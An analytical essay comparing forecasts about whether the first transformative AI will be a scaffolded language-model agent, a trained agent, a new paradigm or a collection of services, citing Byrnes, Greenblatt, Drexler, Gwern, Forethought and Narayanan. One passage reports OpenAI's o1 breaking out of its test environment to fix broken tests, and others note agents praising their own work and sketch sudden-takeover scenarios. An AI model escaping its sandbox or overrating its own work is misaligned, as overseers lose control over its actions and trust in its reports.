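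An engineer who writes a prompt telling a model when to check its work has to know the rule first, and has to express it in words that the model will interpret correctly every time. Training can avoid this difficulty. If the score rewards correct work and penalises wasted time, checking will raise the score on some tasks and lower it on others. Over many thousands of attempts, the model can learn to tell these tasks apart, using details that no engineer has listed. The trained habit can also carry over to tasks that nobody has written instructions for.

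However, this method can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Brown compared a weak model to a pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years and gets no better. He doubted that training GPT-2 to reason would have achieved much, so he thought reasoning models had to wait for a strong enough base model. The method also needs a way to score each attempt. A café that takes a year to succeed or fail gives an agent only one result a year, so the messy work that agents still struggle with is also hard to train on directly. Brown was optimistic about such work, pointing out that Deep Research writes good reports even though there is no simple test of a report's quality.

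Scaffolds can help developers train a model on tasks it rarely solves. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts will probably produce no successes to learn from. If a scaffold raises the rate to one in 100, the same number of attempts will produce about ten. Developers can train the model on those ten and then remove the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. A company can therefore try out a skill in the scaffold and later make it permanent by training. The final model's skill would then seem to come from training alone, even though the scaffold had made that training possible.

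### What remains outside the weights

Even an agent with every skill in its weights needs software to run its tools. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system with three separate parts: a permanent record of events, a loop that calls the model, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where the model's code runs. Engineers can replace the loop without changing the other two. The system keeps passwords and other credentials out of the sandbox so that an attacker who tricks the model cannot get them. A smarter model would still need this protection. But this software does little of the agent's thinking, so the continuing need for it is weak evidence for Herd's view.

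Experiments by Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, are a more serious problem for the training view. He built a scaffold with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a builder wrote the program, and an evaluator used the program and reported faults. He separated the builder from the evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was easier than making the builder critical of itself, though the evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment.

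Rajasekaran first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. A single agent produced one whose games did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced one with a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, he stopped making the builder work on one feature at a time, and it worked coherently for over two hours. But without the planner, the builder attempted less. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks that the new model handled reliably, but it still caught serious faults in harder ones. In a music program, for example, it found a record button that did not record anything.

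He concluded that as models improve, the range of useful scaffolds moves to harder tasks without shrinking. He based this on a handful of projects that he judged largely by using the results himself, so it is weak evidence about how much scaffolds help on average. But it fits the rest of the record, in which old parts of the scaffold became useless while the scaffold as a whole still improved the agent's work at the limit of what the model could do.

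Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes scientific hypotheses using Gemini 2.0 models that Google did not retrain for the purpose. One agent generates hypotheses, a second criticises them, and a third compares them in simulated debates and ranks them. Other agents combine and refine the best ones, and the cycle repeats. Google found that the hypotheses' ratings rose as the system used more computation, although those ratings came from the system's own simulated debates. Researchers at Imperial College London provided better evidence from outside the system. The co-scientist proposed an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, and the explanation matched a result the researchers had not yet published.

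Herd's side can reasonably claim this as a success for structured self-criticism, the kind of executive function he wanted a scaffold to supply. But generating many candidates and keeping the best is also search, which Sutton recommended. Self-criticism may stay in the scaffold longest in fields like this, because testing a new hypothesis can take months of laboratory work, so a training algorithm gets very few scores to learn from.

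Training can also make the scaffold matter more. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, points out that companies post-train a model together with a particular scaffold, and that a different scaffold with better tools for the job can bring out abilities the original left unused. He thinks much of the gap between what models can do and what people see them do comes from the scaffold. If he is right, people who wait for the next model leave some of the current model's abilities unused.

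### Who can afford the training

Training on whole tasks requires access to the weights, a lot of computation and many training environments, which are practice versions of a job with tasks, tools and a way to score the result. The attempts can be expensive. Rajasekaran's music program took about four hours and cost $124 to build. At that price, a hundred attempts at each of a thousand similar tasks would cost $12.4 million, although a company that owns its model would pay less.

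Longer tasks slow research. Brown noted that an experiment on a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks, and researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. He called this the strongest argument for later dates. The delay also favours organisations with enough chips to run many experiments at once.

Small companies could still contribute. Brown recommended reinforcement fine-tuning, a service in which customers supply their own tasks and a scoring method to train a model further. He thought this was a better investment than a scaffold because customers can reuse the data on later, stronger models. But a small company would depend on someone else's model.

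If training matters more than the scaffold, a large programme is more likely to build the first transformative agent than a small team with a rented model. But one programme won't necessarily have a clear lead. OpenAI was the first to announce a reasoning model, but DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon followed. Brown's *RL for LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, attributes most of the progress since 2019 to more data and computation, which any company with enough money can buy.

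### What should happen if this view is right

On the same tasks, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a simple loop should shrink with each new model. If researchers keep moving to harder tasks, they may always find some scaffold that helps, as Rajasekaran did, even as every old one becomes useless. Controlled comparisons can separate these two effects.

The training view should predict a shrinking advantage only for scaffolds that make decisions for the model. Scaffolds that leave decisions to the model become more useful as its judgement improves. Anthropic tested several models on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, and let each one summarise its earlier work when it ran short of space. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. In another test, Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%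 when it could write code to filter its search results.

A scaffold can still affect the date. Suppose it raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, and new models in a simple loop gain ten points every six months. The scaffold then brings the same performance forward by six months. That would make little difference to a forecast that spans decades, but if several programmes were only a few months apart, a better scaffold could decide which was first. It would be strong evidence against the training view if an elaborate scaffold kept the same lead over a simple loop on the same tasks through several generations of models.

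## The case that language models will be overtaken by another kind of AI

Herd and the people who put training first disagree about how to turn a language model into a transformative agent, but both think developers can do it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks they can't. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicted that someone will discover a different and far more powerful way of learning. He thinks a small team could then go from toy demonstrations to superintelligence within two years, or possibly within a week. "Foom" is slang for such a sudden rise.

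### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes's test of general intelligence is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. People have built such companies, and gone to the moon, without a cleverer being assigning tasks and keeping the project on course. He expects language models will never pass this test, however much developers train them or build around them.

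Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that something better than language models exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the cortex starts with random connections and uses more or less one learning method throughout. The method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with that one design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.

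Suppose a firm wants AI to do industrial design. Today, engineers have to adapt a model to the job. Many people who expect AGI from language models think AI will eventually do the adapting. Byrnes thinks the AI won't need adapting, because it will work out the job for itself, as a person would.

The brain is good evidence that a more efficient way of learning is possible, but much weaker evidence that language models can't reach the same abilities less efficiently. Byrnes believes they can't, but he acknowledged that he was stating this without defending it, so his essay mainly explains what would follow if he were right.

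### From obscurity to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train one from scratch. He puts the training at less than a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so Byrnes's training run would take at most about 2 × 10²². One reader of his essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth of thinking, cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, the training run would cost at most about $13,000. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford to build superintelligence once they knew the method.

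He also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps zero to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research, the same step involves millions of person-years of work.

This estimate rests on a difference in how the two kinds of AI would start. A language model copies what people have written, which makes it useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits it to roughly what people already know. The new kind would have to work things out from the beginning, like Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For years, language models would be better at everything it could do, so few people would notice it. By the time it did something new and impressive, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then take it past human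 ability by training it more, running it faster and making more copies.

Byrnes estimated that superintelligence was "probably 5 to 25 years" away as of June 2025, or about 2030 to 2050, but said that nobody really knows. To support the early end of that range, he noted that GPT-4 came out in 2023, only five years after the first large language models in 2018.

He therefore keeps part of the original claim. He still expects the first transformative AI to be an agent, and he expects its makers to be far ahead of everyone else, because a rival a few months behind would already be facing a superintelligence. He doesn't expect it to be a foundation model or to come from a large programme. He agrees only partly about speed, because he expects AI to improve very fast after the discovery but thinks the discovery itself will take longer.

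The argument also depends on language models staying fairly unimportant in the meantime. Byrnes imagines that when superintelligence arrives, people will take language models for granted, as they do mobile phones. If language models made the economy grow ten times faster before then, the system he describes might still be much more powerful, but it would not be the first transformative AI.

### Learning on the job

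Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, came to doubt short timelines after trying to use language models in his own work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write. He rated the results five out of ten, and they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. Such models lack continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after deployment and retain what they learn.

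Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. If the teacher instead sent each pupil away at the first mistake and wrote notes for the next, who also got one attempt, nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became. Users teach a language model in much the same way, by improving the prompt. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that Patel had worked hard to find with it, because the automatic summary of their session had left out the reason for the change.

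This is a problem for Herd's plan to store an agent's memories as text. Byrnes goes further by distinguishing keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He points out that no system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning through which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. He thinks a longer prompt can't replace that learning for a language model either, because an AI that learns so much has to change its weights.

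In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel discussed the practice environments that companies build to train models on browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this work would be pointless if a human-like learner were close, because the learner would soon pick up Excel by itself. He told a story about a dinner attended by a biologist, who had to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher, who said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a worker does a hundred such tasks a day, they differ from one laboratory to the next, and a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved.

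He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to expert systems, older programs in which engineers coded specialists' knowledge by hand. If the comparison is fair, Sutton's lesson counts against some of the training that its admirers recommend, as well as against scaffolds.

Two co-founders of OpenAI share the worry, and both discussed it on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away, and Ilya Sutskever said the next month that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

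Patel's argument supports later dates more clearly than it supports a new kind of AI. He gave even odds that AI would learn office work as easily as a person by 2032. He expected companies to release crude versions of continual learning first and rivals to copy each improvement, so he did not expect the sudden jump that Byrnes did. If developers can add continual learning to language models, the first transformative AI could still be an agent built on a language model, but it would arrive later than the optimists expect.

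Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Patel that the gap is one of degree. People notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning does something similar. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both. Greenblatt thought developers could make up for much of the difference with more data and computation. He expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people.

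One of the *AI 2027* team argued that an AI could make up for learning slowly by pooling the experience of many copies. If it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 20,000 copies working at once could gather the experience they need 20 times as fast as the person. A skill that takes someone 100 days could then take them five, excluding training time. This would work for tax returns, but much less well for winning a war, because nobody can fight 1,000 separate wars for practice. The café that yields one result a year falls somewhere in between.

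### The bear case and the events of 2026

Thane Ruthenis made the most checkable predictions on this side. *A Bear Case* (2025), which he published on LessWrong in March 2025, includes these:

- GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the pattern would continue through GPT-6.
- AI would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025.
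- Reinforcement learning would make models reliable at fixed tasks, but would not help much in fields where answers are hard to check.
- By the 2030s, language models would be very useful tools, and AGI or broadly capable agents would not have come from them.
- Someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and by default it would kill everyone within a year.

He didn't define "beat" or give a measure of improvement, so the first two predictions are hard to score. He expected that AI wouldn't "solve" mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail.

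On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

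The proof of the Riemann hypothesis badly weakens part of the bear case, although it is only one theorem and a person guided the work. Ruthenis had argued that language models mostly solve problems whose solutions are in their training data or close to it, but nobody had written down a proof of this hypothesis before. He had also dismissed an earlier AI discovery because scientists had chosen a problem they knew was easy and then picked the right answer from the AI's list. Nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was easy, and programs checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on a generous reading.

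Later results have also weakened his evidence that language models lack agency. He wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and that if models had any real agency, even AutoGPT would have brought it out. Since then, Claude Opus 4.6 has kept well-organised notes through thousands of steps of Pokémon. AutoGPT was also a poor test, since the FRIDAY scaffold got far better results from the same model.

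Forecasters less sceptical than Ruthenis also underestimated the pace of progress. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that her January 2026 forecast for AI's time horizon on software tasks looked clearly too conservative by early March.

However, his prediction about fields where answers are hard to check has held up much better. Mathematics is the easiest field to check, so a proof is weak evidence that AI can run a shop or café, and the agents Wiblin described in July 2026 still struggled to do so.

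The proof bears on Byrnes's argument because he had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Critics object that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answered that a $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis had long gone unclaimed. Some problems are just hard, though their solutions may look simple afterwards. That reasoning still holds, and the proof shows that such a problem can also be solved quite suddenly. But Byrnes also predicted that language models would help to find the new method only in the way that search engines and software libraries help researchers. The proof seems to count against that prediction, because a language model made a crucial suggestion in it, which is more than a software library does.

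Byrnes would probably not give up his view because of a theorem. In June 2026 he compared language models to chess engines, which get stronger every year but pose no risk of taking over the world. He thinks models can improve indefinitely at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. This makes his view hard to refute with any list of achievements, so a better test is his own one about founding a company, which no language model has come close to passing.

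### Crude versions before good ones

Greenblatt also replied to Byrnes, giving about a 65% chance that AGI, if it arrives before 2035, will come from scaling up language models, including reinforcement learning on agent tasks. He counted full automation of AI research as AGI here. He could not imagine raising the figure above 90% or lowering it below 30%. He gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligence will come from language models, so he too thinks a different kind of AI may well come eventually.

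Greenblatt's 65% is conditional on AGI arriving before 2035, which covers only about the first five years of Byrnes's range. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2035 could accept Greenblatt's figure and still put the chance of AGI from language models by that date at just 33%.

His main reasons, set out under *Foom & Doom 1*, would apply to any new kind of AI. Inventors usually produce a crude, wasteful version of a technology before a good one. So if a gaming card will one day be enough to train a superintelligence, someone with a far bigger computer should be able, more than a year earlier, to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

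Suppose a large programme has 10,000 times as much computing power as a small team, and the new method becomes ten times more efficient each year. The programme could then train any given system four years before the team could. The team has a chance of being first only if most of the gain in efficiency comes in a single step, or if the programme ignores the method. Byrnes expects both conditions to hold, or nearly so.

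Greenblatt also thought developers would train early versions of the new method on human examples or combine them with language models, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes doubted that copying would help, because a clever person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from examples, and that developers only need to find some use for human data.

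Byrnes and Greenblatt also read AlphaZero differently. Byrnes thinks it shows that a program that can reach human level on its own can pass it with very little extra research. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled Go player to one far beyond the best human would take about 30 to 300 times more computation. But if the first run cost $13,000, as Byrnes's figures imply, 300 times more would cost about $4 million, which a start-up could raise. So even if Greenblatt is right, the large programme would keep its advantage only if the first run cost far more than $13,000.

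Another reader objected that natural selection works in small steps, so the brain's method probably consists of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers might find a few of them, build a weak AGI, and then need years to find the others. Byrnes answered that the partial versions would impress nobody, because language models would already do better. This is plausible for products, but specialists would probably notice an AI that learned from far less data than usual, even if it knew very little.

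Greenblatt gave only about a 3% chance to the extreme scenario, in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years for this transition, so his view as a whole should get a probability above 3%. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

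He also treated the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, since people who expected a sudden jump had not predicted that investment. He thought this evidence should roughly halve the odds of a sudden jump. Someone who was 90% sure of a jump should then be about 82% sure, and someone who was 50% sure should drop to about 33%.

### How long the wait might be

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supposed that language models can't become AGI and asked how much that would delay it. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a situation which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so the typical wait for an equally important idea would be another nine years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so an idea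 as important as that would typically take another sixteen.

In a common version of the rule, if t years have passed, the chance of waiting more than s further years is t/(t + s). This gives a 25% chance that the new idea arrives within three years if t = 9, and within a little over five years if t = 16. Both results match Alexander's figures. He concluded that even people who think AGI needs a major discovery should see a real chance of it in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

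The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years in the first case and 48 in the second. The formula is a good argument against assuming that AGI is safely far off because it needs a new idea, but it gives no particular reason to expect the idea soon. Alexander thinks the wait should be shorter than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. But AGI might need two such discoveries, or one larger than either of these.

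Alexander also expected large companies to be the first to use the new idea. He thought developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have enormous computing power ready. While language models keep improving, companies have little reason to gamble on anything else. If improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then carry on from about the same point. Large programmes would then still lead, even if they no longer relied on foundation models. But this assumes that the winning idea needs a lot of computing power, and Byrnes's whole scenario depends on one that doesn't.

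Alexander is not certain the wait will be short. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he listed a bottleneck in continual learning or memory as one argument for later dates.

### If language models find their own successor

Language-model agents might discover the new method themselves. Patel found this very implausible, because people have looked for it for most of a century and the agents can't learn as well as children. He thought that using many agents wouldn't make up for this weakness. The *AI 2027* contributor replied that the agents don't need a brilliant insight. If they did nearly all the programming and helped to analyse experiments, the contributor argued, people and agents together could finish the remaining 5 to 15 years of research in perhaps one to three.

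The Riemann proof makes this more believable, though AI research is harder to check than a proof. A team can test a new way of learning by training a small model, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Researchers would therefore still need judgement about which ideas to pursue. Alpöge supplied much of that judgement for the Riemann proof.

Which system would then count as the first transformative AI depends on how much the agents did. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, language-model agents that found the new method without human help would qualify, even if their successor were far more powerful, because that successor would be the technology that went on to transform the world. If people made the discovery and agents only sped up the work, the successor would be the first transformative AI.

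The answer is different under Cotra's definition, which requires tenfold economic growth. Unless language-model agents had already produced that growth, the successor would be the first transformative AI, no matter who discovered it. The same events could therefore make the part of the original claim about foundation models true by Karnofsky's definition and false by Cotra's.

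## The case that tools and services transform the world first

Herd, Byrnes and the people who put training first all expect the first transformative AI to be an agent. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of separate AI products could do everything such an agent would do, and would probably come first. If he is right, nobody will be able to identify a single first transformative system, just as no single machine caused the industrial revolution.

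### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler called his alternative "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in his sense as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. He contrasted this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited period. A coding agent that fixes one bug and stops is a service by this definition, but it is also an agent in the usual sense because it pursues a goal over many steps. People who argue about whether agents will come first often mean different things by "agent".

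His main example is translation. An outstanding translation program might need extensive knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its task would still end when it finished translating a text. Training it to translate better and more efficiently would focus its computation on translation and would not reward planning about anything else.

The collection of services becomes general because some of them develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres, and none exists. One service interprets the request and asks the staff questions. Others propose designs, build and test a system, and monitor how it performs in use. No single program has to do every job, as long as the services together can produce a program for any job that comes up.

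Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research. If advances in AI automate human tasks bit by bit, they will gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Each advance could then help produce the next without any one system rewriting its own code. He thought a self-modifying general agent would be harder to build than these services. By the time anyone could build one, customers would already be able to buy superintelligent help with almost anything, and would gain little from an unstable agent.

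Language models have weakened the claim that a general agent must be harder to build. Drexler wrote just before they took off, when most AI products did one job each. Today one model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a holiday, and running it in a simple loop makes it a passable agent. His picture of how people use AI has held up better. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, he observed that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. He compared a system of services to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where planners, managers and engineers each did a limited job and no one person understood everything. But his forecast is now hard to refute, because he can count most successful agents as services.

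### Why tools turn into agents

Karnofsky made a similar distinction some years before Drexler. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best by some measure. The tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he expected advanced AI to be a tool by default. The writer Gwern answered him in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and much of that answer applies to Drexler too.

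Gwern's economic argument is that people slow a fast system down. Suppose a job takes ten hours, with nine spent on work that AI can do and one on a person's decisions. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the job takes about 1.1 hours, a ninefold improvement. If AI also makes the decisions at that speed, the job takes six minutes. A firm might accept slightly worse decisions for that gain, and its incentive to remove the person grows as the AI gets faster.

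Chess players who compete with computer help went through this change. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

The other half of the argument is that agents learn better, because they can choose their own computations, data and actions. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 tests. If the system chooses each temperature based on the last result, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in about ten. Gwern gives the harder case of a robot arm. A collection of random arm movements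 would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied recordings of them would have nothing to copy, while a system that can move the arm can keep improving on its best attempt.

The history of language models fits this argument only partly. They got most of their general knowledge from pretraining on fixed data that they did not choose. But Gwern had called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and recommended it for learning to control things. Developers have since used it much as he recommended, to turn pretrained models into agents.

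Gwern also argued that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act and just give its answer. This assumes that the agent has learned when to decline. An AI shop manager that orders far too much stock loses money, whereas a tool that recommends the same order gives the owner a chance to refuse it.

Neither argument shows that one general agent will replace many limited ones. A service can choose its own tests and computations within a bounded job. Drexler also accepted that competition would push people to hand over decisions where speed matters, such as tactical ones in battle. He expected them to keep strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and a person has time to weigh an AI's advice. For example, a company considering a new factory can wait an hour for a human decision, unlike a trading firm.

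Drexler's services have to stay within their bounds, however, and training may make that difficult. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1, given a bounded task, went beyond the expected means by breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is some evidence that AI systems won't divide neatly into services, though one incident doesn't show that they have open-ended goals.

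### Forethought's three paths

Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might manage the arrival of advanced AI, moved the question from the form of the system to the order of its effects. It described three possible paths:

- In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve very quickly. A world much like the present one suddenly faces superintelligent agents.
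- In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes on larger and larger tasks in many industries. Research speeds up but still needs people, and large numbers of workers lose their jobs. Society learns by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability before any explosion begins.
- In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works mostly as infrastructure, built into the platforms people already use, and more independent systems join it later.

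Agents are central to the silent explosion and do much of the work in the turbocharged economy. Only the last path starts with them in a minor role. Forethought leans towards this path, at least in that it expects AI to change how people understand the world before anything like an agentic superintelligence appears. It thinks the eventual change could be as significant as those brought by literacy, computers or liberal democracy.

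Its main argument against the silent path, which resembles Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes, is that technology rarely improves in large jumps, so systems just short of general intelligence should already be able to change a great deal. Forethought adds that existing systems seem close to that point.

This is a good reason to expect useful systems before general ones, but which transforms the economy first also depends on how quickly people adopt each. Suppose useful services exist now and take ten years to transform the economy, while a general agent arrives in five years and takes two. The agent then transforms the economy three years before the services do, even though abilities improved smoothly. If the services take six years instead, they transform it a year before the agent. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a "drop-in remote worker" fits the first case.

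Forethought expects people to adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. In the notes to *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter version of the essay, it cites smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation, which each went from rare to widespread in less than a decade. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, about a billion people were using chatbots every week. Some tools don't need many users. For example, journalists could pass on an AI's forecasts to millions of readers, much as weather forecasters pass on what they learn from satellites.

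Forethought called its answers tentative, and was more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be. It also thought people could change the order, for example by investing in forecasting and coordination tools so that they arrive before superintelligent agents. Predicting the order therefore partly means predicting what funders and companies will choose to build.

### Slow adoption

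The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

They divide the spread of a technology into stages, which a review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Training a new language model is invention, and using it to build a research tool for lawyers is innovation. Diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* add adaptation, in which people change what they do to suit the technology. A billion people can use chatbots before many hospitals or law firms reach that last stage, so Forethought's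 figure for chatbot use isn't enough to predict how fast the economy will change.

They still hold this view in their latest statements, and they take AI's abilities more seriously than their critics often suppose. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. He said the framework would hold unless something, such as rapid AI self-improvement, broke the pattern. He also argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

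In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery without shortening the years of clinical trials that follow. They treat such obstacles as problems to work on and ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

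Obstacles like these would slow a general agent as well as a tool. An agent that designed a drug in one afternoon would still have to wait for the trial. If agents and services face the same delays, whichever is ready first should transform the world first, and useful services are ready now. Agents would overtake them only if they could avoid the obstacles. Drexler otherwise sides with services, but he thinks AI will often avoid such obstacles by replacing whole processes and bypassing inflexible organisations. Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, yet the cars have met resistance, which suggests that a product can work well and still spread slowly.

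Slow adoption also makes it harder to argue that services will be the first *transformative* AI. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy ten times larger than it would otherwise have been, but takes fifty years to do it. That adds about 4.7% a year, raising annual growth from 3% to about 8%. This would be comparable to the industrial revolution and would meet Karnofsky's rough definition, but it would fall far short of the 30% growth that Cotra requires. A forecaster could therefore accept everything in *AI as Normal Technology* and still expect an agent to be the first system to meet her definition, perhaps many decades later.

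Companies' aims could also determine whether tools or an agent comes first. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI can develop in several directions, including tools that help groups of people work together. But they think Silicon Valley is aiming almost entirely at automation, partly because of economic incentives. If that continues, an agent is more likely to come first, whatever the merits of collaborative tools.

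### A field that changed within months

New abilities alone are weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. When GPT-5's disappointing release drew people to that view in 2025, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it was strange to change one's mind over a single product. By the same reasoning, they could treat the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an invention and wait to see what people did with it. Fast change in a whole profession would be stronger evidence against them, and mathematics may be the first example.

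Alpöge and Claude completed the proof in about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050.

Young mathematicians were already worried before this. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected getting an academic post to be harder.

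Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, read the survey as a sign of a dying field. That goes too far, because the question was about people's chances of staying, and many who think about leaving a profession never do. The sample may also overrepresent worried people. According to DeepTech, the three researchers planned a small questionnaire for their own department at MIT, and it then spread to other universities.

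Respondents' spending is harder to dismiss. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this largely to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Gwern's argument about competition predicts this behaviour, which also shows that people can adopt a product very quickly when they can buy it without asking an employer or a regulator.

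So a field can change greatly before the world does, but mathematics has unusually few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A computer can check a proof, and a wrong proof injures nobody. Few other jobs are like that. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI research papers that leading agents wrote. Even in mathematics, people are adapting more slowly than AI is producing proofs. When DeepTech reported on the Riemann proof, mathematicians did not yet understand how it worked. The direct effect on economic growth is also tiny, since very few people prove theorems for a living.

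It is less clear whether the system that proved the hypothesis was an agent. Seventeen million lines in six weeks is about 400,000 a day, too many for Alpöge to have directed one by one. Claude must have done long stretches of the work by itself, which makes it an agent in the usual sense. But it had one theorem to prove and a person to guide the search, so Drexler could fairly call it a service. If the rest of the economy changes in the same way, through many agents that each finish a bounded job for someone, the first transformative AI will be a collection of agents rather than a single one.

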